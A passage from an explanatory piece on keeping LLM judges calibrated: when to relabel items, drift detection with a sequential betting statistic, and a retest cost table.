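Zhang and Yang acknowledge setting these limits by convention, after seeing some of their data. They then tried the limits on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Of the fixed items, 12.5% crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% in the larger collection. The quick check correctly flagged the change but understated its size, so a new version that passes the check still needs the full test.

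If only the wording of the judge's prompt changes, the old labels still apply. If the definition of a correct answer changes, people have to label the items again. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the judge's kappa with the author's labels was 0.89 under an early rubric. The author then added a verdict for answers that were right but slightly overstated, and kappa in a later round was 0.52. Each figure comes from only 30 parts of ten responses, and the two rounds used different responses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But most of the disagreements involved the new verdict, which the first test couldn't have covered.

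A new product, language or chatbot requires newly labelled examples, because the old ones can't contain its mistakes. Netflix started with about 900 labelled texts and added about 300 a week during its tests. The weekly sample included both texts the judge had approved and texts it had rejected, with extra weight on new shows, and Netflix applied its limit to those shows separately. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so Netflix has never run its retuning procedure in live use. People reading the samples still found problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as misleading comparisons between stand-up comedy specials.

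Somebody may edit a judge's prompt or update its software without telling the tester. For hosted models, fixing the model name isn't enough, because a routing service can send requests for the same model to different companies. Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the provider too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes regrading a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the judge or its setup.

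Running an ordinary significance test after every new score would cause constant false alarms. In Li's experiments, it raised one in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each score by

1 + bet × (usual gap − new gap)

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bet depends only on earlier scores. A second total watches for changes in the other direction. If nothing has changed, the chance that either total ever reaches 40 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. With a bet of 0.5 and a gap 0.2 below the usual one, the total grows by 10% each time and passes 40 after 39 scores.

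A fixed set can't reveal that customers have started asking about something new, so the company needs occasional fresh samples as well. For Judge S, the retests would cost:

| Event | What to run | Judge calls | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different compression or new software | The 500 random answers and 200 built errors, compared verdict by verdict | 700 | 0 |
| Reworded prompt, same standard | The same 700 answers | 700 | 0 |
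| New definition of "correct" | The same 700 answers, relabelled by two people | 700 | 1,400 |
| New model version | Everything except the choice of prompt | 2,600 | 0 |
| New product or new chatbot | 300 fresh random answers | 300 | 600 |
| No known change | 50 fixed answers every week | 50 a week | 0 |

Most of these retests need no new labels, so there is little reason to skip them. But the company should occasionally replace some of the 700 answers, because repeatedly choosing prompts by their scores on the same answers would inflate those scores.
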